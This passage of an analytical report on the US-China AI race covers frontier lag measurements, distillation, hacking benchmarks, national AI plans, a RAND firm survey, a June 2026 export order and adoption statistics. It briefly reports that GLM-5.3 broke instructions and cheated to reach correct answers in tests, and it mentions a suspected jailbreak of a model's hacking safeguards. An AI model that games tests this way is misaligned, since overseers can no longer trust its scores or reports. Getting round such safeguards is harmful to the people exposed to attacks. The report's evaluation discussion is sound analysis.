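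Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. People still have to review, test and release the code, and they aren't doing it much faster than before. The study puts the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with a single stage, in which both inputs have equal weight, shows how strict this limit is:

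output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code that AI helps to write, H is the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21 percent, and even an infinite A would raise it by only 26 percent. If A and H both double, output doubles too.

The results are weaker still for customers. Demirer and colleagues also studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some of the stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The additional apps may be bad, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't establish which, and it excludes software that companies write for their own use.

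All this supports the slow view, at least for the tools people were using up to early 2026. The argument about the new employee also gives reason to expect slow spread when AI can do only part of a job. But the limit of 26 percent applies only as long as people do the checking, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already moving that work to AI. If AI becomes good at the later stages too, H can grow as fast as A, and the weak link disappears. This is easiest in software, because computers can test much of the work. Hospitals and shipyards have more stages that only people can do.

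### Whether a better model helps at once

How much a country benefits from a frontier lead depends most on how soon people who already use AI get more done with a better model. If they do so immediately, the country can benefit from its lead even if overall adoption is slow.

The two studies differ on whether the effects of AI tools grow when new models are released. Three leading models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data, and the developers who used AI showed no clear gain over the others after any of the releases. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the comparison would miss any benefit that reached everyone at the same time. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects did follow the timing of major model launches. Their sample is far larger, which is a reason to give their result more weight, but they measured coding activity,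 where the gains are largest and matter least to customers.

So a firm's programmers may well write more code within weeks of a new model's release, while its customers notice little difference. An eight-month lead would then bring Arlia's firms a modest benefit in ordinary business. They could gain more in those months by using their current model more heavily and clearing bottlenecks in the later steps of the work.

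## Whether a lead at the frontier can be kept

A lead of eight months does little for ordinary firms that need longer than that to benefit from a better model. A lead of several years would be worth much more, so the dispute over what the race is for also depends on whether a leader can stay ahead that long. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Because Chinese companies have matched each level of general ability within 14 months, the United States has kept its lead only by continuing to improve its models.

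### How a follower catches up

A follower can start with what others publish. A paper on a new training method saves its readers most of the failed experiments that came before it. Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society, notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that Chinese laboratories usually describe their methods in detail when they release a major model. So American companies can learn from published research too.

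A leader can keep its methods secret, but rivals often develop the same capabilities independently. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI was almost certainly training GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied it.

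Companies can also catch up by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built a coding model this way from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But this only brings a company level with the best open-weight model, and the strongest American models are closed. The method is more useful to Chinese companies that want to catch up with each other. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If one of these companies falls behind, another can take its place as a fast follower.

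To distill a stronger model, a follower has to send it a very large number of questions. The leader can close suspicious accounts, show less of the model's reasoning or sell only to customers it knows, but these measures make the model less convenient for honest customers. Outsiders can't distill a model if the leader doesn't let them use it.

Anyone who stole a model's parameters would have the whole model at once. Graylin thinks software and know-how are almost impossible to secure, and cites reports that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos and that the source code of Claude Code had leaked. These were serious failures, but neither gave anyone the parameters, because unauthorized users can only use a model and Claude Code is a tool that runs the model. A thief who got the parameters would also need chips to run them, and would have to steal again when the next model came out.

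A company can also hire people who know things that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed. About half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, by Graylin's count, so Chinese companies have many people abroad to recruit. Smith warns on Noahpinion that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing Chinese researchers out of the country. But a single researcher usually knows only part of a large project, and that knowledge goes out of date.

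A follower needs computing power to use any of this, so smuggled chips and rented data centers matter even to a company that copies well.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an older American model that is about as good as a new Chinese one. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

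CAISI combines many tests into one score with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task, and CAISI estimates both jointly from all the results. It then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, a model 400 points better solves about 91 percent of them. The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is excellent at math and poor at hacking gets a score in between, and its lag in months depends on how many tasks of each kind the testers include.

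Two other measurements cover only hacking. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
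| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

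The leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between Chinese and American models.

Others put the gap much lower. Graylin says it is two to three months but doesn't explain how anyone measured it. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. In July, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the lead from months to weeks. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.

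The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one set of competition math problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview at 99.5 percent. These problems are now too easy to distinguish the two models. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on it, even by accident.

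Developers also choose which results to publish. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI wrote itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, two government institutes published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

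The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a follower releases a model and grows whenever the leader releases one. Chow wrote six days after Kimi K3 came out, which is when a gap of weeks looks most plausible.

The estimates with a published method mostly fall between four and seven months, and I would trust them over the claims of near parity. Whether the gap is still shrinking is less clear. AISI had measured a lag in hacking of six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag, but Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 is back at six to seven months.

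### GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and published these scores for it and for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attacks developed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attacks developed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The near parity in the first row is less impressive than it looks. CyberGym uses known flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains, and finding new ones is harder. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 percent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. With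 three models within a percentage point of each other, the test may no longer separate the best ones.

The other rows show a clear gap that widens with time. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 produced another 25 attacks and Mythos 5 another 66. ExploitBench gives partial credit for steps toward a working attack, so a model can score fairly well without finishing one, as Kimi K3 did with 32 percent.

Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports the same comparison. The two models' ExploitBench scores are also close. CAISI had earlier scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent, and Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, although the two may not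 have run the test in the same way. So GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 but close to Mythos Preview, which had alarmed governments in April.

Other outside tests support Z.ai's claim of a large improvement. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular also saw it succeed at multistage attacks. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. Someone therefore has to read what the model did to know whether a high score reflects skill or cheating.

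Z.ai came close to matching Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic released it, six months after Anthropic's staff began using it and seven months after its training ended. Z.ai must also have had GLM-5.3 for some time before August, which would shorten the lag. Smith suspects that a fast follower has less reason to hold a model back. He adds that Anthropic has said it has internal models better than Mythos.

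Which gap matters depends on the question. A hospital or a factory can use only released models, so the gap between released models is the one that matters for adoption. An intelligence agency that works closely with a laboratory might use a model months before anyone outside knows it exists.

### How much comes from distillation

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a rival to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic work at roughly half the running cost. Some researchers suspect that GLM-5.2 was distilled from those two models, according to TheNote's summary of the article. Distillation would explain how Z.ai improved so quickly.

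Graylin doubts that distillation or theft explains most Chinese progress. He argues that a country that trains half of the world's AI researchers does not need to copy, and that nearly all laboratories distill from their own models and from each other's. He also thinks Chinese companies get caught more often because American models run on their owners' servers, where the owners can see who uses them, while American companies can download Chinese models and use them unobserved.

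His figures show that Chinese laboratories can make progress on their own, but a capable laboratory can also distill, and has good reason to if it saves money. CAISI's tests don't settle the matter either. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on PortBench and ExploitBench, so it was not a full copy of either. It could still have been partly distilled from them, because distillation often transfers easy skills better than difficult ones.

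GLM-5.3 gives more reason to think that distillation only partly explains how other labs catch up. Anthropic let few outsiders use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had trouble collecting enough of its answers to train on. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 by having it practice hacking tasks in controlled environments. This training doesn't require another model's answers, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Z.ai could still have used answers from GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking and was sold to the public.

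If Chinese companies depend on distilling American models, they will struggle to overtake those models, and American companies can lengthen their lead by restricting access, though they will lose some sales. If Chinese companies mostly do their own research, the same restrictions will drive away customers while doing little to lengthen the lead.

### A short lead against wider use

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how much extra adoption can make up for a lead. Suppose that the usefulness of AI doubles every D months and that Arlia is L months ahead of Brevia. Arlia's best model is then 2^(L/D) times as useful as Brevia's. If a country's total benefit is the usefulness of its model multiplied by how much it uses it, Brevia gets more from AI only if

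Brevia's use / Arlia's use > 2^(L/D)

Use can't exceed 100 percent, so Brevia has no chance once Arlia's own use passes a certain level.

| Lead (L) | Doubling time (D) | Brevia must use AI more than | Impossible if Arlia's use is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 1.41 times as much | 71% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 times as much | 25% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 4 times as much | 25% |

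In the original example, Brevia used AI four times as much as Arlia and was eight months behind. The two countries would be tied if AI's usefulness doubled every four months. If it doubled more slowly, Brevia would be ahead.

Nobody has measured D for a whole economy, and its value depends heavily on what one measures. In the TasteVal study, the best models' efficiency doubled every three months, but the quality of their results doubled only every 14.6 months. To make up for a six-month lead, Brevia must use AI four times as much as Arlia at the first rate, but only 1.33 times as much at the second. People will therefore want to race for the frontier if they expect usefulness to follow efficiency, and to train engineers if they expect it to follow quality.

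In the model, usefulness is the same for every task, though a better AI system adds almost nothing to a task that the old one already did well. The model also assumes that lead and use are independent, but better systems attract users, and so do cheaper ones. For tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude and $6.12 for GLM. If AI speeds up its own development, D gets shorter, and a lead of the same number of months becomes harder to offset.

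The most important omission is any capability that needs only one user, such as breaking into a power grid, because no amount of office work makes up for lacking it. Until Brevia catches up, its best defense is to repair its systems, which it can do faster if Arlia or anyone else with such a model tells it where the flaws are.

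## Which race the United States and China are running

A country that trails at the frontier can still get more out of AI by using it more widely. Many analysts think China has chosen that course, while the United States races to build the best model. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes this as a difference between two theories of where AI's value lies. This contrast fits American companies and the Chinese government. But since 2025 the American government's plans have largely been about spreading American technology, and some of China's leading developers say they want to build AGI.

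### Official plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. On the logistic curve, going from 70 to 90 percent in three years requires a k of about 0.45, which is fast but not absurd, since a k of 0.5 fits polls of American employees. How much the targets mean depends on what officials count, because a phone with a built-in assistant could help meet them without changing how anyone works.

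AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It resembles the Internet Plus plan of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China does pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," a weak commitment by the standards of a five-year plan. The plan also makes "embodied AI," meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines, a target industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

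The Chinese term in that line, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. American readers often take it to mean AGI, but a more direct translation is "general-purpose artificial intelligence." USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises Congress on China, treats AGI and general-purpose AI as different goals. China's "general AI" means broad capabilities that serve goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. Americans who read every use of the term as AGI will therefore see more evidence of a race to AGI than there is.

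Robotics is the clearest case of China turning a plan into products. The Chinese government made embodied AI a national priority in March 2025 and issued national standards for humanoid robots in 2026. It also subsidizes companies that automate. Chinese firms accounted for roughly 90 percent of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026). Unitree sold 5,500 of its G1 model, which is still a small number for a country with as many factories as China.

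CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds that China backs robots both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think that a truly general AI has to learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, China's work on robots is part of the race for the frontier as well as the race for adoption.

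The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI." It proposes removing regulation, building data centers faster, discouraging state AI laws and having the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. It also backs open-weight models. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from federal lenders.

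Data centers and light regulation also help at the frontier, but the export program is a plan for global distribution. That plan matches what Trump's advisers were saying. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." Senior officials under President Biden had believed the opposite. The official American goal changed with the president, while the companies kept trying to build the strongest models they could.

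### Money

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings counted $650 billion of AI spending announced for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In July, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) put the year's spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is about a ninth of the average for the four American companies.

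The gap in private investment was even wider in 2025. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a summary of Stanford's AI Index, gives $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. That comparison is unreliable because much Chinese money reaches companies through state-run investment funds.

These sums are clearer evidence of what each country can afford than of what it wants, since a company that cared only about adoption would also build data centers. A more informative sign is that, as Transformer notes, the Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

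Osaji (2026) explains in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the Five-Year Plan also gives the central government control over where data centers go, because local governments were building them without knowing much about demand or electricity supply. A national network is meant to pool underused data centers so that companies can rent them cheaply. This should help many firms use AI, but it would not give one developer the enormous cluster of chips that a frontier laboratory wants.

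### What 1,181 companies build

Most claims about the two countries rest on official plans or a few famous companies. In August 2026 RAND published a study of the other firms, "AI Development in the United States and China." According to its introduction, reproduced in Zhou (2026), *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, the worry behind the study was that China might get to AGI first by another path if the American approach ran into limits. American companies had bet heavily on one design, the transformer behind today's language models, while Chinese plans promoted robots and brain-like "neuromorphic" computing.

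Liu (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the study in *美智库*, describes the method. RAND's researchers gathered 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept for-profit firms headquartered in either country that had direct evidence of developing their own AI, which left 743 American and 438 Chinese firms. AI agents, mostly running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched for information about each firm and classified it.

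| Share of firms | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Develop foundation models | 19% | 19% |
| Sell only software | 61% | 26% |
| Work on humanoid robots | 2% | 12% |
| Work on self-driving vehicles | 7% | 14% |
| Serve manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Serve transport | 15% | 26% |
| Serve energy | 6% | 12% |
| Serve health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% |
| Serve scientific research | 10% | 5% |
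| Serve cybersecurity | 7% | 3% |

About a fifth of firms in both the United States and China develop foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. RAND found that firms in the two countries used similar techniques. Transformers were the most common design in both, at 28 percent of American firms and 27 percent of Chinese ones. Reinforcement learning was equally common in both countries, but American firms mostly used it to tune language models, while Chinese firms mostly used it to control robots and other machines.

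The sector figures support the common claim, but the United States has nearly as many firms in manufacturing and transport as China does. They make up a smaller share of its industry because the American sample is larger. In manufacturing, 15 percent of the American sample is about 111 firms, and 30 percent of the Chinese sample is about 131. In transport, the counts are roughly 111 and 114. The gap is wider in humanoid robots, with about 15 American firms and 53 Chinese ones.

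The data are too limited to support much more than this. RAND's researchers checked the AI agents' work by hand for only 25 firms. They kept the categories where people and the AI agreed more than 90 percent of the time, but agreement on 23 of 25 firms, for example, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 75 to 98 percent. The researchers could not determine the model design for 56 percent of American firms and 68 percent of Chinese ones. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) adds that the evidence came mainly from English sources, and that much Chinese development happens inside state companies, power grids and banks that publish little. It counts more than 140 Chinese makers of humanoid robots, although many may not train their own AI.

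The study also counts OpenAI and a small startup as one firm each, so equal shares of foundation-model developers don't mean equal effort. A race to the frontier may involve only three or four companies in each country.

### Chinese companies at the frontier

Some of those few Chinese companies have stated their ambitions openly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further at its cloud conference in September 2025, describing AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence that could improve itself as the ultimate goal. Such statements also attract engineers and investors, in China as in California, but DeepSeek's decision to publish original research instead of selling simple applications of other people's models suggests that its ambition is sincere.

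Chinese developers are also working on AI that does AI research. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that developers could already see a practical way to achieve it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that major policymakers were in the room. Chinese officials have therefore heard the idea from their own engineers, even if it does not appear in AI Plus.

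The way Chinese companies release their best models looks more like a race for adoption. On April 30, 2026, RAND examined the nine busiest providers on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models. All six Chinese providers had released their flagship models as open weights, while none of the three American providers had. Google and OpenAI had released only scaled-down open-weight models, and Anthropic had released none. The gap was much smaller for open-weight models of any kind, which 15 percent of American firms and 17 percent of Chinese firms in RAND's sample had released.

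### The order of June 2026

American policy has tried to protect the frontier and spread American AI at the same time, and in June 2026 the two goals conflicted. On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national. The order applied "whether inside or outside the United States," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

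The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's description. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the department cited a possible "jailbreak," a way around the safeguards that stop people from using the models to hack. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes the company's warning that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

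Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export controls to the mere use of a model. Export controls normally cover the transfer of goods or sensitive technology. The abandoned rule of January 2025 would have restricted the export of some models' parameters, which a foreigner does not receive by asking Claude a question.

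The order responded to a real danger. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose it, accept that a model this good at hacking could give a hostile user serious advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. But restricting access by nationality is a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal or a foreign spy using an American's account. The order also locked out many of the people who build American models. At the leading laboratories, up to 70 percent of technical staff were born abroad.

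By July 1 the department had reversed its decision on Fable 5, though the administration had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Competitors had already used the episode to promote their own products. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three releases responses to the order. The advertising probably was a response, but training a model takes longer than a few days, so the products must have been nearly finished already.

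A foreign hospital that builds its records system on an American model has to trust that the model will still be available next year. The export program depends on that trust, and the order showed that Washington could remove a model in one evening. The two goals don't always have to conflict. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and most customers don't need a model with the strongest hacking abilities. The government could hold back a few dangerous models and promise steady access to the rest. But it would have to announce in advance which models it might withdraw, and in June it gave foreign customers no warning.

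### Who gains from the race story

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not consider AGI imminent.

The companies' record gives this argument some support. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models,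 said it would let China take the lead. When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to China.

Anthropic and Nvidia also drew opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, and Nvidia, which sells them, wanted looser ones. Each position suits the company that holds it, although a company can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. A profit motive is a reason to check a company's claim about China, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

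The critics' accounts need the same scrutiny. Much of Transformer's article is based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls. The essay in The Wire China predates Luo's speech and the models that made self-improvement a practical subject. The critics make a strong case about the Chinese government's plans but a weaker one about what Chinese companies would do with more chips.

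### Preference, shortage or both

One explanation for China's emphasis on adoption is that its leaders prefer it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. The timing supports this, since Internet Plus came seven years before the American chip controls of October 2022. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, sees AI Plus as continuing the Party's long-held view of AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals.

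Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip supports the same conclusion. After Washington allowed some sales to China, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the chip, though it was better than anything they could get at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country that put building the best model above everything else would not refuse the better chip. The refusal is good evidence against a sprint to AGI in the next two or three years, but it fits just as well with a plan to reach the frontier later using Chinese chips that Washington can't cut off.

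The other explanation is that China has too few chips to do anything else. Brookings considers it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete with American ones on computing power, and describes how they get by with less. Some store a model's numbers in only four or eight bits to save memory. Others use "mixture of experts" designs, which run only part of the model for each request. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asia so that they could use American chips, which suggests that they were not content with adoption.

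The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese open-weight models, calls their free release a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent on China, backed by state policy and capital. Osaji finds official support for openness as early as the 2017 AI development plan. Others see the releases as a necessity. A company with a slightly weaker model has a commercial reason to give it away, because few customers would pay full price for it and some will buy cloud services or support later, so the state may be encouraging what the companies would have done anyway.

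Some of the pattern reflects the two countries' different industries rather than a strategy or a shortage. China has more factories to automate, while the United States has expensive doctors and security analysts whose time AI can save. Huxiu points out that Chinese plans promoted brain-like computing as well as robots, yet Chinese firms were no more likely than American ones to work on brain-like computing. Beijing can supply money, orders and places to test products, but it seems to have much less influence over which technology a company chooses.

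The evidence suggests that the Chinese government and the leading Chinese laboratories want somewhat different things. The government has put adoption first since before chips were scarce. DeepSeek and Alibaba also want to reach the frontier, but the chip shortage holds them back. The two aims can support each other. CSIS notes that early productivity gains could help pay for better models and infrastructure.

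Beijing could join a race to AGI fairly quickly if its leaders changed their minds, because China already has the laboratories and engineers. American officials would probably see the change in how China handles chips before it appeared in a published plan. Beijing would let its laboratories buy every H200 they could get, or gather its domestic chips into one cluster for a single developer.

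## Who is ahead in adoption, at home and abroad

Beijing made AI adoption its top priority before chips were scarce, but it is hard to tell whether China is ahead, because the available figures are too far apart to measure the same thing. Microsoft estimates that 16.4 percent of working-age people in China used generative AI in early 2026, about half the American share. An official Chinese agency counted more than half of the population as users by June.

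### Ways to count adoption

Researchers can count the people who use AI, the firms that use it, the tasks done with it, the money spent on it or the robots installed. They can also count tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Which of two countries ranks higher can depend on the measure, even if every count is accurate. Suppose fewer people use AI in the imaginary country of Arlia than in neighboring Brevia, but each gives it more tasks. Brevia's model is cheaper and uses more tokens per task. Brevia could then lead in users and tokens, while Arlia leads in tasks and spending.

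| Per 100 workers, per day | Arlia | Brevia |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 30 | 60 |
| Tasks done with AI | 150 | 60 |
| Tokens processed | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Money spent | $1.50 | $0.30 |

Brevia leads in users and tokens, while Arlia leads in tasks and money. The number of useful tasks matters most for Ding's theory but is the hardest to measure. User numbers are much easier to collect, so people quote them more.

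The Anthropic Economic Index comes closest to counting tasks, because Appel and colleagues classified a million conversations with Claude by the work involved. In 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of use on Claude's website and apps, India for 7.2 percent and Brazil for 3.7 percent. Coding made up more than half of use in India but about a third worldwide. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its data can't show whether the United States or China is ahead.

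### Surveys that disagree

CSIS collected three earlier comparisons and found that they contradict each other. Even within one survey, the ranking depended on the wording. In July 2024 the software company SAS and the polling firm Coleman Parkes reported that 83 percent of Chinese organizations were "using GenAI," compared with 65 percent of American ones, but that slightly more American organizations had "fully implemented" it.

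In McKinsey's survey of March 2025, respondents in Greater China and North America were about equally likely to use AI regularly for work, at 56 and 57 percent. In Greater China, 25 percent used it only for work and 31 percent used it both at work and privately. In North America, the shares were 15 and 42 percent, so quoting the work-only figures alone can make China look far ahead.

These surveys are now history, and the newer figures differ even more.

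| Measure | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations using generative AI (SAS) | 65% | 83% | July 2024 |
| Respondents using AI for work (McKinsey) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | March 2025 |
| People aged 15 to 64 using generative AI (Microsoft) | 31.3% | 16.4% | January to March 2026 |
| Share of the whole population using generative AI (CNNIC) | not covered | over 50% | June 2026 |
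| Factory robots in operation | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | 2024 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. It draws on anonymous usage data from Microsoft's own products rather than surveys, and adjusts the data for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The United States ranked 21st, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 percent. China was around 68th, level with Guatemala and Peru. ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the American share rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter, while the country stayed in 21st place.

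The Chinese figure is an end-of-June count by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state agency, reported in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Six months earlier, CNNIC had counted 602 million users, or 42.8 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

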